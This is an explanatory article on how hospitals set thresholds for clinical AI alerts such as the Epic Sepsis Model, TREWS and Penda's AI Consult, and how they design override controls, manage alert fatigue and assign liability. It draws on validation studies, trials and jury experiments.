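Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them. At a threshold within the range Epic suggested, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

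For 1,000 admissions, the arithmetic is:

- Patients with sepsis: 2,552 ÷ 38,455 = 6.6%, or 66 patients
- Cases caught: 33% of 66 = 22
- Cases missed: 66 − 22 = 44
- False alerts: 17% of the 934 patients without sepsis = 159
- Alerts reviewed per case found: (22 + 159) ÷ 22 = about 8

This counts each patient once, so repeat alerts about the same patient would take the total above 181.

Staff would also have already known about many of the 22 cases the model caught. The paper, as Fierce Healthcare quotes it, found that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

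Epic had reported better results. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. A hospital comparing two published accuracy figures should first check that both are based on the same definition of sepsis.

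### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering the threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts. The table shows this trade-off for the same 1,000 admissions. The middle row uses the Michigan results, and the other two use assumed values for a model of similar quality.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alerts | Alerts per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
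| Higher (assumed) | 15% | 94% | 10 | 56 | 56 | 7 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 33% | 83% | 22 | 44 | 159 | 8 |
| Lower (assumed) | 60% | 60% | 40 | 26 | 374 | 10 |

The last column makes the lower threshold look cheap, at ten alerts per case instead of eight. But that is an average over all the cases, including the 22 that the hospital was already catching. The 18 extra cases cost 215 extra false alerts, or about 12 each. A hospital should lower its threshold only as long as:

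extra false alerts ÷ extra cases caught < harm of one missed case ÷ harm of one false alert

If the staff agree that missing a case is ten times as bad as a false alert, they should reject the lower threshold, which would add 12 false alerts for each extra case it caught. They should also reject the higher one, which would avoid only about nine false alerts for each extra case it missed. The harm of a false alert includes unnecessary antibiotics as well as time spent at the bedside, so people who know about both should set the ratio. A vendor's default threshold also implies such a ratio, even if no one at the hospital has agreed to it.

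### The second Epic model

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. At each site, the researchers chose the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 encounters, which are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

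| Health system | Threshold score | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alerts | Alerts per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 29 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 | 4 |
| Emory | 37 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 | 4 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 | 5 |

The second version did better than the first at every site and every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version on the same patients. The 2021 figures are therefore out of date for hospitals that have switched. But Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

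No hospital can safely copy another's threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Thresholds set for the first version are also unsuitable for the new one. Hospitals in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* had set the first version to alert at 5, 6 or 8. A hospital that kept such a setting after switching to the new version would flag many more patients than any of the four sites in the table.

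The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers left them out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet, since those scores vary too much. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they count as missed, sensitivity there falls to about 42%. Faster blood tests might help them, but a lower threshold would not, because hospitals are advised to ignore their scores.

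Another reason for caution is that the model was already sending alerts during the study. The definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Some alerts may therefore have been counted as correct partly because they prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not test whether the new alerts saved lives.

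### TREWS and the limits of comparing quick and slow responses

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, alerts clinicians to possible sepsis and asks them to record their own evaluation of each alert on a page in the system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how the TREWS developers used five years of hospital data and tried to reduce false alerts by accounting for other illnesses that resemble sepsis. After feedback from clinicians, they also made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, which gives staff less warning but better evidence that something is wrong.

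Over two years at five hospitals, the sepsis alert system produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about 67 per 1,000. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. The system's sensitivity was 82%. Of the evaluated alerts, 38% concerned patients with confirmed sepsis, so staff evaluated fewer than three alerts for each confirmed case.

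Patients also did better when clinicians responded quickly. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of more than 590,000 encounters in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* adds that antibiotics started 1.85 hours sooner.

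However, patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or a slow response, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Such a difference could produce a gap in mortality even if the alerts had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 flagged patients, 600 have a typical infection and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have several illnesses at once and a 25% risk. Doctors recognise the typical cases easily and respond to 80% of them within three hours, but to only half of the complicated ones. Mortality would then be 14% after a quick response and 19% after a slow one.

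Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and diagnoses, but the record may not show how confusing the case looked or how busy the ward was. The bias could also run the other way, with a simple comparison hiding a real benefit if doctors hurry to the sickest patients. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign wards or hospitals to have the alerts or not.

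Comparing TREWS with the first Epic model can't show whether good design made the difference, because the two systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis, setting and institutional support. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* acknowledges these differences, but still makes a version of the argument for design, crediting the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design TREWS.

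Randomized evidence on sepsis alerts mostly concerns how quickly patients are treated. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts, but the strength of that finding depends on the quality of the comparisons in those studies.

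### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda sets the boundaries between AI Consult's alert colours in written instructions to the LLM, with example notes for each colour, rather than with a numerical threshold. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because an officer can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but officers would have had to change their note-taking drastically to avoid them, so Penda relaxed the rule.

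Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers on 30 January 2025. For the other half it ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. At first the alerts made little difference, and both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red rating still in place ("left in red"). Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that the system was often too slow to give advice in time. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

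Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, its managers coached officers to write notes during the visit, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to help the others, and discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. They also sent officers their own figures. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

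Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors the physicians found in the records of officers who had it.

| Type of error | First month | After active roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (could be chance) | 16% fewer |
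| Treatment | 4% fewer (could be chance) | 13% fewer |

The coaching probably helped, but the software became faster and the officers gained experience at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The physicians also saw only the written record, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. Visits with the tool also took longer (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it). Eight days later, similar shares of patients said they were not feeling better (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance).

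Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. An officer who takes the green tick as proof that her treatment is right would be wrong about a third of the time, by these physicians' standards. The error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% for every colour, so the colour did not help her judge that choice.

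Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among users of the tool, but hardly changed in the other group. A hospital that keeps the threshold it set at launch may find a few months later that staff have stopped making the mistakes the alerts were meant to catch.

The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which began four days after the roll-out study ended, followed 9,691 patients of 103 officers. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the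 trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

An expert panel again judged the users' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. The panel also reviewed how officers responded to 1,000 red alerts. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 716. Officers were offered no incentives to use the tool this time, which may explain why they left so much sound advice unused. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier roll-out, and anything they learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

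### When staff stop responding

Figures on how staff respond to AI alerts are scarce and measure different things. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. The Kenyan officers had to acknowledge every red alert, and rejected the advice outright in 23% of the cases reviewed. An override differs from an unacknowledged alert because a clinician who overrides has at least seen the advice.

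Ignoring alerts is a reasonable habit when seven out of eight are false, but it puts the eighth patient at serious risk. It also means that lowering the threshold to catch more cases can help fewer patients. The lower threshold in the earlier table would produce more than twice as many alerts as the 2021 Michigan threshold. If staff acted on 80% of alerts at the Michigan threshold but only 40% at the lower one, they would treat 18 of the 22 cases caught at the Michigan threshold and 16 of the 40 caught at the lower one.

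More accurate alerts may not be enough to reduce the burden on clinicians. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. Each alert still takes time to read, check and answer, and some hospitals also ask for a written reason when the clinician disagrees.

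### Sending fewer alerts, or sending them elsewhere

*Suppression* stops the software from repeating alerts. Wong and colleagues modelled a rule for the second Epic model that blocks further alerts about a patient for eight hours. It cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of those that remained were still false. The rule needs an exception for a sharp rise in the score, because otherwise a patient who gets worse an hour after a nurse has dismissed an alert won't trigger another for seven hours. Hospitals can also suppress alerts that staff can't act on. Penda stopped AI Consult from asking for tests that its clinics did not offer.

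*Grouping* combines alerts about the same patient. Modi points out that tools from different vendors often run in one record without coordination, so their alerts overlap or contradict each other. A patient's falling blood pressure might set off a sepsis alert that recommends fluids and a heart failure alert that recommends restricting them. If both appear in one message, the doctor can at least see the conflict before acting on either.

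*Passive display* leaves information where staff can find it without interrupting them. AI Consult's yellow bell works this way, and so does a watchlist. The choice between a pop-up and a watchlist also affects how accurate the alerts need to be. Wong and colleagues calculated 21 to 35 alerts per case for a pop-up that means "sepsis within 12 hours", but only four to eight for a list of patients who may develop sepsis at some point in their stay. With passive display, however, staff have to remember to look. An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in only about 60% of visits.

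*Routing* sends the alert to someone with more time to check it. In *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis*, a hospital sent its alerts first to a telephone service and later to nurses' mobile phones, and the time from triage to diagnosis fell after each change. This was a before-and-after comparison during a wider effort to improve sepsis care, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Nurses who receive the alert also need permission to act on it, such as by taking blood cultures, or they will only pass the interruption on to the doctor.

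### Matching alerts to the capacity to act

A hospital with 100 admissions a day might have a team of nurses who can assess 12 flagged patients a day. At the 2021 Michigan rate of 181 alerts per 1,000 admissions, the model would flag about 18 patients a day, and six would go unseen. With the higher threshold from the table, it would flag about seven and the team could see them all, but it would catch only 10 of every 66 cases instead of 22. It may be better to keep the lower threshold and have the team start with the highest scores, or to add another nurse. Some hours would also be busier than the daily average suggests, since Wong and colleagues found that alerts cluster just after admission.

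For outpatients, the shortage may appear weeks later. At the conference covered by Becker's Hospital Review, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine described software that finds signs of heart disease on scans and heart tracings. Each finding leads to an ultrasound and then an appointment, and both have waiting lists. If the software sends 30 patients a week to a clinic with 20 free ultrasound slots, 120 people will be waiting after 12 weeks, and a new patient will wait six weeks. Patients with false alarms will be in the same queue as patients with heart disease and patients whom doctors referred without AI.

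## Making it possible to override the AI

Clinicians who have time to answer an alert also need a way to disagree with it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in a Nevada emergency department, where the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman, found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with so much fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

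A "Reject" button would not have helped Hart much, because a protocol and a colleague had already turned the alert into an order. Hospitals therefore have to design both the on-screen controls and the rules about who may use them.

### Seven controls

| Control | What the clinician does | What makes it work |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Takes the advice for this patient | The button names the action, such as "Order blood cultures", instead of "OK" |
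| Modify | Changes the drug, dose or timing | She can edit the advice in place, and the record keeps both versions |
| Reject | Keeps her own plan | The button is on the same screen as "Accept" |
| Postpone | Sets the advice aside until a stated time | The alert returns then, and goes to someone else if her shift has ended |
| Ask a colleague | Sends the case and her doubt to a named person | That person is on duty and has time to answer |
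| Report a fault | Tells the team that runs the tool | Someone investigates and replies |
| Switch the tool off | Stops it for a patient, a ward or the whole hospital | Someone on every shift has the authority, and staff know how to work without the tool |

Clinicians need separate buttons for rejecting advice and reporting a fault. The advice to give Hart's patient fluids was wrong for her, but the software may have worked as designed. If the blood pressure reading had come from the patient in the next bed, that would have been a fault, and it might have affected other patients too.

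National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed its members in early 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Where hospitals used scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. The true share could be lower, because the union campaigns against the way hospitals use AI and nurses who had run into problems may have been more likely to respond. There is also a good reason to lock scores. If staff overwrite them, nobody can check later how accurate they were. A second field beside the score, where nurses enter their own assessment for colleagues to see, would record their judgement and preserve the original score.

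Postponing an alert is useful only if it comes back at a better time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that postponing an alert saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because the alert kept reappearing. The study suggests a longer interval between alerts or a limit of two or three per visit. Such a limit suits advice on smoking, but for a patient who may be deteriorating, the software should send the alert to another person once it reaches the limit.

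### Soft stops and hard stops

A soft stop interrupts the clinician but lets her go ahead with her plan. A hard stop blocks the plan until she changes it or takes a significant further step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses the terms this way, but *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that the prescriber has to respond to before moving on. By that definition, AI Consult's red alert is a hard stop, even though the officer can keep her plan after acknowledging it. A hospital should therefore ask the vendor exactly what a clinician has to do to get past each alert.

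Hard stops can work well. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes one that blocked unnecessary tests for a bowel infection. The test can't distinguish patients whom the bacterium has made ill from those who merely carry it, and the infection causes only 10% to 20% of diarrhoea among inpatients. Testing someone whose diarrhoea has another cause can therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis and needless treatment. The hard stop reduced unnecessary testing, with no reports of harm from delayed tests.

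*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an alert that was almost a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment. It also cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, which helps to explain why hospitals are tempted to take the choice away. Some hospitals remove an option from the ordering screen. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found that this led to fewer laboratory tests and lower spending, but those savings don't rule out that some patients missed tests they needed. Clinicians who can't see an option may not realise that there is anything to override.

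A hard stop is justified when the blocked action is almost always wrong, the record contains the facts needed to confirm that, and a delay does little harm. Someone must also be able to lift the block at any hour. A tenfold overdose of a common drug usually meets these conditions, but a risk score rarely does. Going by the Boston data, software that kept each of the Epic model's sepsis alerts open until someone started antibiotics would obstruct staff caring for about six patients without sepsis for every patient who had it.

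Hospital policy can turn a soft stop into something close to a hard one. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells a case from the Wall Street Journal. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not take her patient's leukaemia into account. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved an override, and Beebe said she could face disciplinary action if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

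### Why refusing should be as easy as accepting

Beebe could follow the alert without asking anyone, but refusing it required permission and put her own record at risk. On a screen, the difference in effort is usually smaller, but it recurs with every alert. Suppose a nurse answers 30 alerts in a shift and thinks 24 of them are wrong. If accepting an alert takes one click, but rejecting it takes about 40 seconds because she has to open a menu, type a reason and enter a password, she would spend 16 minutes rejecting those 24. She could accept all 30 in about a minute, and much of the resulting work would fall to other people.

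Officers in the Kenyan trial left a lot of sound advice unused, and they might have followed more of it if refusing had taken some effort. But that effort would also have discouraged officers who were right to refuse. When a decision deserves a pause, the software can prompt the clinician for the finding that supports their choice, whether they accept or reject the advice. Accepting advice should take more effort than refusing it when accepting could do serious harm, as with a chemotherapy dose.

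### Recording the reason

Some soft stops let the clinician continue only after she gives a reason, as *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* describes for alerts about unnecessary scans. A short list of reasons gives usable data if each entry leads to a different response. For a sepsis alert, the list might look like this:

| Reason | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
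| Data wrong or out of date | The weight belongs to another patient | Engineers look for the fault |
| Another cause explains the finding | Leukaemia explains an abnormal blood count | Clinicians review whether the alert should allow for it |
| Unsafe for this patient | She is on dialysis and the advice is to give fluids | Clinicians add an exception |
| Already done | Antibiotics started an hour ago | Engineers stop the repeat alert |
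| Patient declines | He does not want more blood tests | The treating team talks to him, and the tool stays as it is |
| Other | Optional text | Someone reads the comments every month |

Override reasons such as "clinical judgement" or "not indicated" are of little use because they fit almost any refusal. Clinicians in a hurry may also pick the first reason listed, so the hospital should check a sample of answers against the patients' records before changing the tool.

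Requiring staff to type a reason for overriding the AI, but not for accepting its advice, pushes them towards accepting, especially on a busy shift. Clinicians may also hesitate to write something that a lawyer could later use against them, and they can get past the box by typing a full stop. Making the box optional avoids these problems. A brief note such as "on dialysis" would have been enough to explain Hart's refusal.

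A clinician's reason for refusing the tool's advice should go into the patient's record, so the night nurse doesn't start the fluids the day nurse refused. The tool should then stop alerting on the same grounds unless the patient's condition changes. The team that runs the tool can also look for patterns in the reasons. If 30 of 200 refusals in a month involve dialysis patients, for example, the team can change the fluid advice for that group and tell staff it has done so. Staff who never hear what happens to their reasons will soon stop giving useful ones. But a refusal doesn't prove the tool was wrong, so developers should not retrain the model as if every refusal were correct.

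*Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey in Wales, found that patients and clinicians wanted clinicians to be free to reject AI advice, but some worried that clinicians would reject it without good reason. A hospital can address that worry by having senior clinicians review a sample of both accepted and rejected advice, instead of counting how often each clinician rejects it.

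### When the AI has already prepared the order

When a tool drafts an order, it fills in the drug, dose, route and duration, so the clinician's task becomes more like proofreading. She may agree that a patient needs an antibiotic and sign the draft without noticing that the dose is too high for his kidney function.

In *Automation complacency*, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) use the term "decision substitution" for cases where the software in effect makes the decision. They argue that this happens whenever a recommendation is too complex for anyone to assess its basis in a reasonable clinical time. A vendor may sell the tool as decision support, while staff under pressure to work faster adopt its recommendations with little or no checking. In one of their examples, software rates a patient fit to go home with physiotherapy, although he can't walk on level ground and lives in a building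 with stairs at the entrance and inside. A clinician who signs that discharge order has not made an informed decision unless someone has asked about the stairs.

An explicit authorization should cover one action for one patient. Before she signs, the clinician should see:

- the patient's name and date of birth, and exactly what will happen and when
- the measurements behind the draft, with the time of each
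- any important fact that the software could not find and she has to confirm
- when the draft expires if nobody signs it, and how she can cancel the action after signing

The record should then show her name, her role, the time and any changes she made.

The details shown in a draft order matter, for example when the AI proposes fluids for suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Alert Applications*, a project covering 34 hospitals, describes a standard care package that includes 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 1.8 litres for a woman who weighs 60 kg. A draft headed "Sepsis bundle" with a "Sign" button would not show her doctor that volume. A better draft would read "1.8 litres of intravenous fluid, starting now. No information on dialysis or heart failure. Please confirm." An "Approve all" button would undo these precautions, as would software that carries out a draft because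 nobody objected in time.

### Nurses, targets and disagreements

Nurses often have to act on alerts without the authority to refuse them. Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools, without guidance on who is responsible when one makes an error. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says in an interview that nurses sometimes receive tools that nobody asked them to help develop or govern (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). He wants a working triage nurse involved whenever a hospital redesigns triage.

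National Nurses United went further in 2024, when its president called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the union does not rule out that AI could help its members.

Union contracts have given some nurses a say in how their hospitals use AI. Beebe used hers to request a formal discussion before UC Davis Health introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. Nurses wanted to know how quickly they had to respond to its alerts, and Beebe says managers had few clear answers. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital have also won protections on AI in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of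 the technology soars* (2026).

Hospitals have good reason to want quick responses to sepsis alerts, but a target of starting antibiotics within an hour of every alert can reward the wrong behaviour. With the Epic model's accuracy in Boston, full compliance would mean giving antibiotics to about 85 patients without sepsis for every 100 flagged. The 34-hospital project instead measured whether the nurse notified the patient's doctor or other provider within 60 minutes, which is safer because it leaves the treatment open. A hospital could also count alerts that a clinician has evaluated at the bedside, a target that Hart's refusal would have met.

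Even a target for evaluating alerts takes staff away from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires staff to evaluate each one, which he says takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser told Scientific American that it tests and monitors its tools and that care teams make the decisions.

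Hart's disagreement ended well because a doctor happened to overhear it. A written procedure would make a good outcome depend less on luck. When a nurse objects to an action, staff should delay it and continue with care that nobody disputes, such as repeating the blood pressure. A named doctor should come to the bedside within a set time, perhaps five minutes for a patient in Hart's situation. If they still disagree, a senior doctor on call decides. A junior doctor needs to be able to use the same procedure when a senior colleague insists on following a score. The hospital should also promise not to discipline anyone for a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong.

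The procedure must also let nurses challenge a doctor who they think is wrong to dismiss an alert, so that a patient's treatment does not depend on the nurse's tactics for persuading the doctor. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes nurses who reviewed the chart before telephoning a doctor about a sepsis alert, so that they could defend the alert. They also learned to avoid calling at certain times of day and to gauge whether the doctor was in the mood to hear about an algorithm.

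Someone on duty at night must also be able to suspend the tool. Suppose that at 03:00 a laboratory connection starts attaching results to the wrong patients, and sepsis alerts appear for half a ward. If only the AI committee can switch the tool off, staff will receive false alerts until its members arrive in the morning, and may miss real cases. The hospital can let the senior nurse in charge at night suspend one alert, all alerts on one ward, or the whole system. Patients also lose the tool's useful warnings when it is suspended, so staff should start manual checks as soon as it goes off. An on-call engineer should find the cause of the fault before anyone turns the tool back on.

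### Blame for following and for refusing

A clinician can be sued for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. Few real cases are available to study, so researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to act as jurors in the case of a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, so the doctor had either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice.

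*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows participants' ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

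| AI advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint, since the paper gives 60.07 on a seven-point scale.

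All four groups judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, her choice made little difference to how they judged her. A doctor who wants only to avoid blame should therefore accept advice that matches standard care, even if she suspects it is wrong for her patient.

The incentive may be weaker than the first experiment suggested. Among US adults, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023, although the samples differed. Both studies also used a single cancer case, with none of the competing expert testimony that jurors would hear at a trial. And because the patient always came to harm, neither study measured a doctor's overall risk of being blamed, which is:

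chance of blame = chance of harm × chance of blame if harm occurs

Suppose a doctor thinks a recommendation is wrong. If she accepts it, the patient has a 20% chance of harm, and a jury would blame her for that harm 40% of the time, so her risk of being blamed is 8%. If she rejects it, the chance of harm falls to 5%, and even if a jury would blame her for that harm 60% of the time, her risk is only 3%. Rejecting the recommendation is safer for both her and the patient, provided her judgement is sound.

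Radiologists face a particular problem because some institutions store an AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A patient's lawyer could then show that the software found what the radiologist missed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports an experiment on this situation by Grayson Baird and colleagues, in which two groups of 652 and 682 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The participants were members of the public, as jurors would be, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

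| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist's legal position was worse if the AI had found the abnormality she missed, and not clearly better if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants about the AI's errors helped her, and it helped more in the brain bleed case. A hospital that measures how often its tool is wrong may therefore protect its staff in court as well as its patients.

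The order of work also affected blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after. This gives radiologists a legal reason to prefer a commit-first workflow, but the second reading did not help the patient in this case, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

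Baird, who also worked on this study, warns that fear of disagreeing with the AI leads radiologists to order unnecessary follow-up tests. The fear may fade with use. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists in Britain's National Health Service were at first wary of overriding a chest X-ray tool but soon became comfortable doing so. They reasoned that they had the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analyzed each X-ray in isolation. The evaluation relied on a small set of interviews and did not follow the outcome of any lawsuit.

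*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, reports two studies. According to Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when AI was involved in the harm than when only a doctor was. Their reactions were milder if the doctor seemed to be working actively with the AI instead of just relying on it. This gives hospitals a reason to show patients real oversight, but milder reactions don't prove that the oversight is real, because a hospital could make its review look more thorough than it is.

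### Should the clinician carry the blame?

Critics of current practice argue that the clinician takes the blame for a system she can't control. She did not choose the model or its threshold, can't inspect how it works and may not be allowed to ignore it, yet she signs the order. *Diffused responsibility* treats this lack of control as part of the problem and calls for ways to give clinicians more control. It also suggests "risk pooling", in which several parties share the blame and the cost of harm according to the degree of risk.

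The opposing view is that a person must be responsible. A patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool." Software can't apologise to a family or lose its licence, and the clinician at the bedside may be the last person who can stop a mistake. If she could blame the tool, she would have less reason to check it. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of junior doctors said that the clinician alone was responsible when care involving AI went wrong. The rest divided responsibility among some combination of the clinician, the hospital and the developer.

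This is a strong argument for holding people answerable for the harm, but not for holding the clinician answerable for all of it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates legal liability, the clinician's duty to review outputs, the hospital's duty to choose and monitor its tools, and the vendor's duty to provide accurate software and be open about it. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, he would have had to explain why he did something he believed was dangerous. The charge nurse would have had to explain why she repeated the order after hearing his objection, and the hospital why its protocol made no exception for dialysis patients. If the vendor had known that its model did not account for dialysis and had not told the hospital, the vendor would have shared the blame.

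## Reading an AI output for an individual patient

Few outputs come with as plain a reason to doubt them as the dialysis catheter that Hart found, so it helps to read every one in the same order:

1. What exactly does the tool predict, and over what period?
2. Does this patient resemble the people on whom researchers tested it?
3. Which inputs are missing, old or wrong?
4. What does the number mean here?
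5. What does the clinician know that the tool does not?
6. What would the result change?

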